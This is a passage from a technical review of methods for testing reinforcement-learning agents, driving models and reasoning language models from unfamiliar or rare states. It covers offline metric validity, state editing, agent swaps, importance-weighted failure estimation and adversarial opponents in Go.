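Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 variants of a more modern driving model on longer routes with traffic. They measured performance with a *driving score*, the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and other violations. Two of the best measures from the earlier study were less correlated with performance here. The correlation with the driving score was only 0.22 for the left, straight or right measure and 0.56 for the thresholded relative error.

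Their own measure gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain. They ran each network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and used the variation in its outputs as the weight. This raised the correlation to 0.69, or 0.80 when they used several networks to estimate uncertainty. Tests with small real vehicles gave broadly similar results, although plain action error predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes. The method assumes that a network is uncertain where it is likely to fail, but a network that has forgotten a state may be confidently wrong there. The method also can't detect that failure unless the recordings include the state.

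### When offline scores predict driving well

Some newer offline scores match the results of interactive tests much more closely. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving, scores the path a system plans for the next four seconds on measures that include collisions, staying on the road, and progress. The path doesn't have to match the human driver's, so a safe alternative can score well.

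Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, an interactive test in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 across eight systems. They report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems for the older measure, distance from the recorded path, but the seven pairs of values they list give −0.14. A good error measure would have a correlation near −1, so distance is not a useful guide by either figure.

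Eight systems are a small sample, and some still ranked differently in the offline and interactive tests. SafeDrive came third offline and fifth in the interactive test, although it had the best offline results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately, so this explanation remains unproven. They also suggest that small delays add up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses few points in NAVSIM, but on a full route it may miss a green light, wait for the next one and run out of time.

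Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added different starting points to an offline test. They generated camera views from positions up to two metres to either side of where the human driver was after four seconds, and at various distances along the road. Each planner produced a path from the original view and from each new one. Across 83 planners, the added views raised the offline test's correlation with an interactive score from 0.83 to 0.89. They also exposed failures that the ordinary interactive test missed.

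The score gives more weight to added views that are close to where the system planned to be. This makes it a better predictor of normal driving but brings back the visitation problem, because a failure in a position the system would rarely reach has little effect on the total. The unweighted results would be more useful for finding latent failures.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports the most favourable result for offline scores. Waymo trained one type of model at different sizes and with different amounts of computing power. As computing power increased, both the offline loss and the number of failures in simulated 30-second drives fell. The paper attributes the weaker link between offline scores and driving performance in other studies partly to differences in the designs and training objectives of the models they compared.

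This supports using offline loss to track progress within one family of models, but it doesn't show that the loss can pick the safer of two models trained with the same computing power. The simulation counted both collisions and large differences from human progress as failures, so it partly measured imitation.

Some offline scores may mislead even when the design is fixed. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of one driving model. The overall offline score and the progress score rose with driving performance, but checkpoints with better offline collision scores tended to drive worse. One possible reason is that the other cars in the offline test followed their recorded paths regardless of what the model did.

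For this reason, two surveys, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), treat offline scores as supporting evidence. The second also recommends pairing an offline score with an interactive test.

Interactive tests also have gaps. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, so completing them all without a failure would show only that a system's failure rate is below about 1.4% on routes of that kind. The benchmark's driving score can also differ by about five points between runs of the same model. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) questions whether the benchmark's comfort check, whose thresholds come from another setting, still measures what its designers intended.

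### Changing the test to fit the failure

More episodes help detect failures that the agent can reach from the normal starts, and the 3/p rule gives the number needed. To test a state that the agent never visits from those starts, an evaluator has to start the agent there, or close enough for it to get there. The agent should then act for itself long enough to show whether it recovers. Checking only its first action would take fewer steps but would miss compounding errors.

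When only recorded data are available, it helps most to add examples of the actions and mistakes that the new policy is likely to make. Running the policy in the environment is a safer final check, because it shows what happens after actions the data don't include.

An agent that keeps learning needs tests at several checkpoints, as the frozen Pong agent showed, and this leaves fewer episodes for each. If an evaluator runs 3,000 episodes at one checkpoint and sees no failures, they can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 there. If they split the same number of episodes evenly across ten checkpoints and again see no failures, they can rule out only a rate of 1 in 100 at each checkpoint, though they can still rule out an average rate of 1 in 1,000 across the ten. Splitting the episodes is likely to be more informative if the skill tends to disappear and return during training.

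## Testing an agent from states it would not reach itself

An evaluator has to find states the agent would not reach itself and then work out what a failure there means. Witty and colleagues developed a method for this and applied it to DQN agents that play the video game Amidar. The method requires access to the training environment but not the training record.

### Three criteria and two measures

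The method compares three values for a state s. The agent's estimate, v̂(s), is the return its network predicts from s onwards. Its actual value, v_π(s), is the average return it goes on to collect. The best value, v*(s), is what an optimal policy would collect. A capable agent meets two conditions, where δ and β are small tolerances:

- |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ, so the agent predicts its own return accurately.
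- v*(s) − v_π(s) < β, so the agent does nearly as well as possible.

An agent has high *repetition* performance if these conditions hold in every on-policy state. It has high *interpolation* performance if they hold in every off-policy state, and high *extrapolation* performance if they hold in every unreachable state. For interpolation and extrapolation, the conditions apply to the Q-value of every action, including actions the agent would not choose.

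An agent with a lookup table could score well on interpolation just by visiting every reachable state during training, so Witty and colleagues consider extrapolation the real sign of generalisation. Interpolation matters more for measuring forgetting, because an agent can only have practised a skill in states it could reach.

Each criterion covers every state of its kind, so a single bad state is enough to refute it, while no sample of good states can prove it. In practice, the researchers measure two quantities in a sample of states:

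- *Value estimate error* is v̂(s) − v_π(s). It is positive when the agent expects more than it gets.
- *Total accumulated reward* is the average reward the agent collects from s until the episode ends.

An evaluator needs to measure both the reward an agent collects from a state and the error in its value estimate. Suppose an agent expects 10 points from a state and collects 2, so its value estimate error is 8. An evaluator can use the reward to compare two agents that start from the same state, but can't tell from the reward alone whether an agent played badly, because the state may have been nearly hopeless. The error can also miss bad play. An agent that expects 2 points and collects 2 has an error of zero, even if a good player would have collected 20.

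### Random actions, human players and agent swaps

An evaluator can find off-policy states by letting a different policy play first. Witty and colleagues did this in three ways. In each case, the agent under test took over after n steps, where n was a multiple of 100 from 100 to 900.

| Source | Who plays before the test begins | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | The agent itself for n steps, then 10 or 20 random actions | The new state may be almost the same as a usual one, or the episode may end during the random actions |
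| Human starts | A person, for n steps | People may play for novelty or fun instead of points |
| Agent swaps | A different trained agent, for n steps | The two agents may play alike |

For the human starts, four people played 30 games each. The researchers picked 75 recordings, each longer than 1,000 steps, and took nine states from each, for a total of 675. For the agent swaps, they used five agents with different network designs or training. When they tested one of these five, they took states only from the other four.

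Random actions are easy to generate but tend to keep the agent close to its own path, since many of the moves cancel out. Human play can lead much further away, but it takes time and requires an interface that people can use. Agent swaps avoid both problems if the agents play differently enough. An evaluator should check this by measuring how often the agent under test visits the other agents' states in its own games.

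None of these sources shows which feature of a state caused a failure. After an agent swap in Amidar, the player's position, the enemies' positions and the completed parts of the board may all be unfamiliar at once.

### Editing the state of Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid and earns a reward the first time it completes each line segment. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The game has no randomness, the player always starts in the same place, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. An agent could therefore score well by learning a route instead of how to avoid enemies.

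Witty and colleagues built a copy of the game called Intervenidar, which lets an experimenter change the board before play begins. They made five kinds of change:

- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They moved one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its path.
- They added a vertical line segment in a random place.
- They filled in between one and four line segments, as if the player had already completed them.
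- They moved the player to a random free position, with at least one tile between it and any enemy.

These starting states are unreachable in the original game. For example, the player cannot have completed a segment before its first move. But the rules stay the same, and the agent can later return to states it knows from training. Each edit changes only one feature of the board, which makes the cause of a failure clearer.

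The main agent was an improved DQN. The researchers also tested its four earlier checkpoints, taken 10 million actions apart, and three agents with smaller networks. One had half the units in its fully connected layers, one had half the channels in its convolutional layers (the layers that process the image), and one had no final convolutional layer. Two more agents began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions.

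### What the edits revealed

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left less of the level to complete. Filled segments and new player positions caused the worst failures. In these games, the agent mostly stood still and often failed to complete a single segment before the game ended.

The agent's value estimates were also wrong. In the normal game, the errors were small and fell about equally on either side of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states, the agent always overestimated its return. The conditions with the largest errors also had the lowest rewards, and Witty and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent acts badly where it misjudges a state's value. However, the link arises partly because the error is the gap between the estimate and the reward. If the estimate stays at 10 while the reward falls from 10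 to 2, the error rises from 0 to 8. The correlation therefore does not show that bad estimates caused the bad actions.

Changes to the training had mixed effects:

- Training until the reward levelled off improved play in the normal game but slightly reduced generalisation.
- Smaller fully connected layers improved generalisation more than the other reductions in network size.
- Fifty random actions at the start of each training episode nearly doubled the reward from human starts and in all five edited conditions. This agent beat the main agent in every condition, including the normal game.

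Random starting actions have a large and consistent effect. The decline with longer training is much smaller and needs confirmation from repeated runs. All these results come from one game and one type of agent.

### Checking whether the changed game is harder

A low reward after an edit may simply mean that the edited game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of edited game and compared its reward with the baseline.

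| Change | Reward of an agent trained on that change, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Added line segment | 94% |
| Moved enemy | 74% |
| Removed enemies | 14% |
| Filled line segments | 77% |
| Random player position | 90% |

The specially trained agents did nearly as well as the baseline with filled segments and new player positions, so difficulty explains little of the main agent's collapse in those conditions.

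With enemies removed, even the agent trained for that condition reached only 14%. This is odd, because removing enemies should make the game easier, and something may have gone wrong in that agent's training. A low score by the main agent there proves little, because the experiment doesn't show that this type of agent can do better.

Agents can also be compared with people. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on Atari games they had changed by overwriting values in the game's memory. Most of the changes were meant to make the games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball approaches the agent. This should not matter to a player who watches the ball, but earlier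 work had found that Pong agents use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is.

More than 120 people each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a changed version for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, which added police cars that constantly chased the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse.

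The comparison somewhat favours people, because they played the changed version last, after more practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not. But these advantages don't explain why an agent would lose more than half its score in an easier game.

Stopping the cars in Freeway also differs from the Amidar edits because it changes the rules for the whole episode, so the test measures how well the agent adapts to new rules. Witty and colleagues class such changes as transfer learning instead of generalisation to unreachable states. The Space Invaders change is closer to the Amidar edits. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields one or three pixels to the right, which people often do not notice.

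Agents that received a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels coped better with changes of colour, as expected, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed.

### Taking over from another trained agent

If some agent has already succeeded from a state, that also shows the state is manageable. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh used this idea to test agent swaps on a much larger scale in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots, with ten agents for each combination of robot and training method.

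Each agent generated 200 episodes. The researchers kept the 100 with the highest returns and took five states from each, early enough in the episode to leave time for the test. They then placed another agent in each state and counted a failure if the robot fell over within a fixed number of steps. The original agent had gone on to earn a high return from the same state, so recovery was possible.

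The table shows the agents' average failure rate, first when they started from their own states and then when they started from the states of other agents trained with the same method.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% → 38.0% | 0.6% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% |
| Two-legged walker | 0.8% → 26.9% | 0.3% → 36.9% | 0.0% → 70.1% |
| One-legged hopper | 0.4% → 32.6% | 0.5% → 19.8% | 0.9% → 56.5% |
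| Four-legged ant | 0.6% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% |

The ant is hard to tip over, which probably explains its low failure rates. With the other three robots, agents that almost never fell when started from their own states often fell when started from states that a similar agent handled well. Failure rates varied widely between agents. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 33.9 points, so some agents coped with most of the unfamiliar states and others with very few.

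The researchers also tested PPO agents trained to tolerate errors in what they observe. On the humanoid, these agents failed 77% of the time when they took over from other agents trained the same way. Their training had prepared them for small disturbances around familiar states, but the swaps put them in quite different states.

In videos of the humanoid, each agent held its upper body in a fixed posture and balanced in its own way. An agent that took over from another may have failed because it had to change the robot's posture while keeping it upright, which it rarely or never had to do in its own episodes.

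Lan and colleagues also checked whether an agent's Q-values could be used to predict its failures. When SAC agents controlled the humanoid from other SAC agents' states, the average Q-value was 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded, compared with 590 in their own states. These lower values are compatible with the overestimates in Amidar, because an agent can give an unfamiliar state a lower value than usual and still overestimate the return from it. The Amidar researchers compared each estimate with the return that followed, whereas Lan and colleagues compared estimates between states.

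The warning is also unreliable. The standard deviations were 136 for failures and 182 for successes, so the two groups overlapped heavily. For the hopper, the averages were 337 and 355, too close to help much in deciding when to hand control back to a person.

### Was the skill forgotten or never learned?

The humanoid agents may never have encountered the other agents' postures during training, and the Amidar agent never started with a filled segment, so their failures do not prove forgetting. To find out whether an agent has lost a skill, an evaluator has to test its earlier checkpoints from the same state.

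| Results from one state across checkpoints | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent fails at every checkpoint | It never learned the skill, or nobody could succeed there |
| It succeeds at several early checkpoints and fails at all later ones | It lost the skill during training |
| It alternates between success and failure | Its policy is unstable, or it repeatedly loses and regains the skill |
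| It succeeds at only one checkpoint | The success may be due to chance |

Another agent's success from the state shows that the task is possible from there. The checkpoints also have to be close enough together, because an agent could learn and lose a skill between checkpoints 10 million actions apart.

Comparing many checkpoints can also produce false signs of forgetting. Suppose an agent has always had a 20% chance of success from a certain state, and an evaluator runs ten episodes at each of five checkpoints. There is a 15% chance that at least one checkpoint succeeds five times or more, although the agent's ability has not changed. Among 1,000 such states, about 150 would seem to show that the agent had once been much better. The evaluator can use one set of episodes to find the best checkpoint and a new set to check whether it was better.

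Earlier checkpoints are also a useful source of states. The evaluator can let an early checkpoint play for a while, save the state, and then let both that checkpoint and the final agent continue from there. This is an agent swap between two versions of the same agent. It tests whether the final agent still does as well as it once did in the kind of state it used to visit. If it does worse, the experiments described earlier, such as restoring old examples to the training data, can help establish the cause.

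Witty and colleagues tested several checkpoints but reported only average rewards for each condition. Earlier checkpoints did slightly better, which is consistent with forgetting, but averages cannot show what happened in individual states. For example, if an early checkpoint succeeds from 30 of 100 states and the final agent from 28, the agent may have lost the ability to succeed from two states, or it may have lost it for 20 and gained it for 18 others.

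If performance declines in an off-policy state, the agent may have lost something it had practised, whereas in an unreachable state it can only have lost an ability it had generalised from other states. Training on other data can cause either loss, but old examples from the state itself could prevent only the first, because the agent has none from an unreachable state.

Sometimes an agent stops using information because its own habits make that information unnecessary. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding* and illustrates it with a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals earns 1 point; the other loses 1 point. The agent can remember the signal, but after some training it always takes one path when the signal is green and another when it is purple. From then on, it can choose the right goal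 from its position alone.

The researchers trained agents with PPO in this maze and then added a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. Performance dropped because the agents, once off their usual path, could no longer choose the correct goal. The agents could have taken the same route in the original maze, so the ice only forced them into states that had always been possible.

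The final agent's mistake does not show whether it ever used the signal in the middle of the maze. An early checkpoint might have used it while the agent was still trying different routes, and later training would then have removed the skill. If no checkpoint chose correctly after slipping, the agent probably adopted the shortcut before learning the full rule. *Breaking Habits* (2025) cites Lan and colleagues' results as evidence for policy confounding, and each humanoid agent's reliance on a fixed posture fits that description.

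### Training from more starting states

If narrow experience causes these failures, starting training episodes in more varied states should help. The Amidar agent with 50 random starting actions is an early example. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further for agents that are tested on tasks they did not train on.

They call a state reachable if some policy has a nonzero chance of encountering it during training, so they do not use Witty and colleagues' threshold α. A new task is reachable if it begins in such a state. An agent can do well on every reachable task simply by learning what to do in every reachable state. An unreachable task, such as one with a new background colour that no action could produce, requires the agent to generalise.

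Explore-Go begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, between zero and a maximum K. The agent then tries to solve the task as usual, starting from the state it has reached. It learns only from the steps after the exploration phase.

A small experiment shows why this could help even in unreachable states. An agent has to walk to the centre of a cross, and each of four training tasks has its own starting position and background colour. On the best paths, the agent can choose the right direction from the colour alone. In 100 training runs, ordinary PPO learned the four tasks but did not reliably handle a new colour. With Explore-Go and up to eight random steps, the agent learned more slowly but eventually did about as well on the training tasks and significantly better with the new colour. The agent had seen every position with every training colour, so colour no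 longer predicted the right move.

The first results on larger games were weak. The researchers trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 games in Procgen, which generates levels automatically. On new levels, Explore-Go made no significant difference in 11 games, seemed to help in three, and may have slightly hurt performance in two. The researchers suspect that their exploration method did not find enough new kinds of states.

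A revised version of the paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), reports better results. In Four Rooms, an agent has to reach a goal through doorways whose positions vary. The researchers trained DQN and PPO agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, with 20 training runs for each method. Explore-Go improved the test results of both, and also helped a PPO agent navigate a first-person three-dimensional maze.

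A method that explored throughout training covered more of Four Rooms than Explore-Go but generalised less well, and its value estimates were less accurate. If an agent makes an exploratory move and then does not follow its own policy, it may never learn how well that policy would have done from the new state. Explore-Go follows the policy from the new state, which gives it better targets for its value estimates. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this effect.

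Explore-Go keeps unusual states in the training data until the end of training, so it might also reduce forgetting. Neither paper tests this directly, because both measure performance on new tasks rather than in states the agent once handled and then stopped visiting.

Self-Trajectory Augmentation, a related method by Lan and colleagues, comes closer to such a test. It restarts some training episodes from the agent's own old states, which it selects using Q-values. In most settings, SAC agents trained this way failed less than a third as often when started from other agents' states. The method required no extra training steps and did not worsen performance from normal starts. Revisiting old states may have preserved skills the agent would otherwise have lost. But the agent also trained from more varied states, which could have produced the same improvement without reducing forgetting.

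### Language models that continue from unfamiliar reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator can insert text into this reasoning that the model would not have written. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) did this in two tests of 15 publicly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, using mostly mathematics and programming questions.

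The *recoverability* test uses questions that the model has already answered correctly. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning partway through, insert the first fifth of the model's own reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. The model succeeds if it returns to the original question and answers it correctly. The inserted text is in the model's usual style but doesn't belong to the question it is answering.

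The *guidability* test uses questions that the model solves at most once in eight attempts. The model continues from the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning, so this test is the closer match to an agent swap.

On mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts, the average success rate after a distraction was 74.9%. The table compares six models' results with their ordinary scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

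| Model | Ordinary score | Success after a distraction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |

In the mathematics results, a model's ordinary score is a very poor guide to how well it recovers. The correlation between ordinary and recovery scores across all 15 models is about −0.2, and it disappears without AM-Thinking-32B. A high ordinary score is therefore not in itself a sign of poor recovery. These results support a weaker claim than Li and Goyal's conclusion that stronger models are often more fragile.

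Distractions did the most harm at the beginning, before the model had restated the question. When the researchers kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the average success rate rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B, which stayed below 60%. The other models may therefore have failed largely because they lost track of the question rather than because they could not reason after an interruption.

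Guidance from stronger models rarely helped. No model solved more than 9.2% of a shared set of difficult mathematics questions. The models already found these questions hard, so their low scores are less surprising than their failures to recover on questions they had shown they could answer.

Small models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B's solutions recovered less well than those that learned from QwQ-32B's or Qwen3-32B's, even though all the training solutions were correct and the small models scored similarly on benchmarks. Further training with reinforcement learning closed this gap. One possible reason is that a model makes mistakes during reinforcement learning and earns a reward when it corrects them, whereas it gets less practice at recovering when it learns from correct solutions.

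Li and Goyal also compared checkpoints of models with 3 billion weights. When a model had trained on only 600 or 800 carefully selected examples, checkpoints with similar benchmark scores differed widely in their ability to recover. With 8,000 or more examples, the differences were small. Someone who chooses a checkpoint by its benchmark score alone could therefore pick one that recovers much worse than another from the same training run.

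## Finding and estimating rare failures with data from weaker agents

An evaluator who tests an agent from chosen states has to decide which states to try, and if the agent rarely fails, most of them will reveal no failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) use the agent's training record to choose the states. Agents fail much more often earlier in training than at the end, so the record can contain many failures even when the finished agent almost never fails. If the finished agent still fails in the same kinds of situation, an evaluator can use the old failures to find the remaining ones.

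### Predicting failure from the starting condition

The *starting condition*, x, is whatever the evaluator can set before an episode begins. In the two environments that Uesato and colleagues used, it is the shape of a race track or the initial pose of a simulated humanoid. Chance events during the episode also affect the outcome, so an agent may fail from a given x on one attempt and succeed on the next. Let f*(x) be the probability that it fails. The method estimates this probability and uses the estimate to choose tests:

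1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed.
2. Discard the earliest episodes, when the agent fails very often.
3. Train a small network, f, to predict the probability of failure from the other recorded information.
4. Draw a large pool of starting conditions from their normal distribution and calculate the predicted risk of each for the agent under test.
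5. Run the agent from the condition with the highest predicted risk. If it succeeds, draw a new pool and try again.

Making a prediction takes far less time than running an episode, so the pools can be large. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at a time.

The predictor needs data from weaker agents because the finished agent provides too few examples of failure. If an agent fails once in 110,000 episodes, collecting even ten failures would take about 1.1 million episodes.

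The predictions can be useful even when they are far too high. Suppose the predictor gives two poses failure probabilities of 20% and 2%, while the true values for the finished agent are 0.02% and 0.002%. Both predictions are a thousand times too high, but they still rank the poses correctly, and the common factor cancels out when the evaluator estimates the overall failure rate.

### Correcting for the choice of starts

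Guided tests exaggerate the failure rate because they favour difficult starts. Importance weighting corrects for this. The evaluator draws starting conditions from the normal distribution and accepts each one with probability √f(x). After running the agent from T accepted conditions, the evaluator estimates its failure rate as

p̂ = Z · (1/T) · Σ Cₜ / √f(xₜ)

Here Cₜ is 1 if the agent failed on run t and 0 otherwise. Z is the average of √f(x) over a very large sample of normal starting conditions, and the evaluator can calculate it without running the agent. The acceptance step multiplies how often a condition appears in the tests by √f(x)/Z, and the estimate multiplies each failure by Z/√f(x), so the two factors cancel. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the predictor is poor, provided f is never zero where the agent can fail.

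The square root makes the estimate as precise as possible. If P(x) is the normal probability of a condition and q(x) its probability in the tests, the variance of the estimate depends on

Σ P(x)² · f*(x) / q(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to P(x) · √f*(x). The evaluator doesn't know f*, so f is used instead.

Suppose that 9,900 of every 10,000 poses are ordinary and 100 are awkward, and that the predictor is exactly right about both kinds.

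| | Ordinary poses | Awkward poses |
|---|---|---|
| Number drawn | 9,900 | 100 |
| Chance of failure | 0.01% | 25% |
| Chance of acceptance (the square root) | 1% | 50% |
| Number accepted | 99 | 50 |
| Expected failures in the tests | 0.0099 | 12.5 |
| Weight of each failure | 100 | 2 |
| Weighted failures | 0.99 | 25 |

The weighted total is 25.99 failures per 10,000 poses, or 0.26%, which is what the evaluator would expect from running all 10,000. The guided test needs only 149 runs. Its estimate is less precise than one from 10,000 random runs, but random testing would need about 12 times as many runs to match the guided test's precision.

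In this example, sampling in direct proportion to the risk would give an estimate no more precise than one from random testing, because 96% of the runs would start from awkward poses and a rare failure from an ordinary pose would carry a very large weight. If chance plays no part after the start, f* is either 0 or 1, so taking its square root changes nothing.

### Results for driving and a standing humanoid

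In the driving task, a failure is any collision with a wall. In the humanoid task, the robot has to stay standing and fails if it falls. The researchers trained five agents for each task and deliberately made them reliable. For example, training on tracks with sharper turns cut the driving agents' failure rate roughly twentyfold.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes to find one failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
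| Guided episodes to find one failure (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Random episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Guided episodes to estimate the failure rate | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows give the number of episodes needed for the estimate to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The humanoid agents had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so estimating their failure rate by random testing would have taken longer than training them. In the median case, a random test of 300,000 episodes would have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no failures. The first two humanoid figures come from the best checkpoint of each agent, which the researchers chose with the same method.

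Finding a humanoid failure took about 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with guided testing. Including the 70 minutes it took to train the predictor, guided testing was about 61 times faster. With ten times as many candidate starts in each pool, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 33 to 11 for the humanoid and from 5 to 3 for driving.

The method saves fewer episodes for estimating a failure rate than for finding a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every common kind of failure.

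Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Guided testing quickly ruled out the weakest checkpoints and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

To check the ranking, the researchers ran each checkpoint for 160,000 random episodes, which took 231 CPU-days in all. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last checkpoint was not the most reliable. Either forgetting or unstable learning could produce this pattern.

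### Do late failures resemble early ones?

The method works well only if the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where weaker versions failed. The accurate estimates suggest that this was true in both tasks, because common failures that the predictor had missed would have made the estimates erratic. The researchers could check the accuracy only because they had measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes, a check that someone using the method to save time won't have.

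Forgetting can break the assumption. An agent might learn to handle a certain pose early in training and lose the skill near the end. The method discards the earliest failures, so most of the remaining record for that pose consists of successes, and the predictor rates the pose as safe.

In the numerical example, suppose the agent now always falls from 100 of the 9,900 ordinary poses. The true failure rate rises from 0.26% to 1.26%, but the evaluator still accepts only 1% of the forgotten poses. As a result, 149 guided runs have a 37% chance of including none of them, compared with 22% for 149 random runs. When the guided runs miss them all, the estimate will typically be about a fifth of the true rate. The guided estimate is still correct on average, because a single failure from a forgotten pose counts as 100, but an evaluator with time for only one test may get a misleadingly low estimate.

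A simpler way to use the training record is to rerun the starts that caused failures, beginning with the most recent. This took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a humanoid failure. For one humanoid agent, however, none of the old failures recurred, although the agent still failed from other starts. In driving, the agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test, and none of these caused a failure.

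*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the final agents from thousands of starts in training logs, which shows how often the outcome changed from the logged one.

| Task | Starts rerun | Failed in training, now succeeded | Succeeded in training, now failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Judging by the final agents' failure rates, about 31% of the parking agent's failures came from starts where it had succeeded during training. The figures were about 58% for the humanoid agent and 44% for the driving agent. Failures during training may therefore seem a poor guide to the final agents' failures.

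However, many of these changes may be due to chance. An agent that falls from a given pose half the time will often succeed on one run and fail on the next. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, ran each humanoid and driving start ten times because those simulators are not deterministic. If chance alone caused the changes, about as many starts would go from success to failure as from failure to success, and the humanoid counts are close to that. The parking agent had clearly improved overall, but some of its 20 new failures could be due to forgetting.

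Biagiola and Tonella's tool, Indago, also learns from the training record, but it can take a start and repeatedly change it to raise the predicted risk, rather than picking the riskiest start from a random pool. It found 50% more failures than the random-pool method across parking, humanoid and driving tasks. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago by also rewarding variety among the starts it tests, so that the search covers more kinds of failure.

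On training episodes held back for testing, Indago's predictors identified only 17% of failures in parking, 12% in driving and 48% in the humanoid task. The researchers had favoured predictors that raised few false alarms, and a search can succeed without finding every kind of failure. Missing so many would be a bigger problem when estimating the failure rate. The search also changes the starting conditions in ways that leave their sampling probabilities unknown, so an evaluator can't simply reweight the results to get a rate.

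Xu and colleagues replace the predictor with a *world model*, a network that predicts an episode step by step from its starting condition. With 50 test runs per task, their best versions found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 in the humanoid task and 12.2 in driving. The best combinations of older predictors and search methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference was not statistically significant. The world model learns the agent's behavior from the training log without using the final policy, so it too can miss skills the agent lost late in training.

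These methods also search only the starting conditions that the environment normally provides. They can find a failure in far fewer episodes than the 3/p rule requires for random testing, but they can't test an off-policy state that the agent never reaches from those starts. Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid poses from another agent's episodes. This resembles an agent swap, but the agents under test had trained on poses from the same collection.

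### Opponents trained to exploit Go programs

In a two-player game, the opponent's moves help determine which positions an agent reaches, so a trained opponent can lead the agent from a normal opening into positions it rarely or never sees in its own training games.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) used this approach against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits* per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

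The researchers trained an opponent to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could use the outputs of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. At first it would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it started against an early checkpoint and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose. As in the failure-prediction method, weaker versions of the agent provided successes that the opponent could learn from.

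The first opponent tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second opponent learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This second opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. Even at 10 million visits, it won 72% of 50 games against KataGo without the block on early passing. Training the second opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

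The opponent is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. An evaluator who looked for states where KataGo's estimate was uncertain would have missed this weakness.

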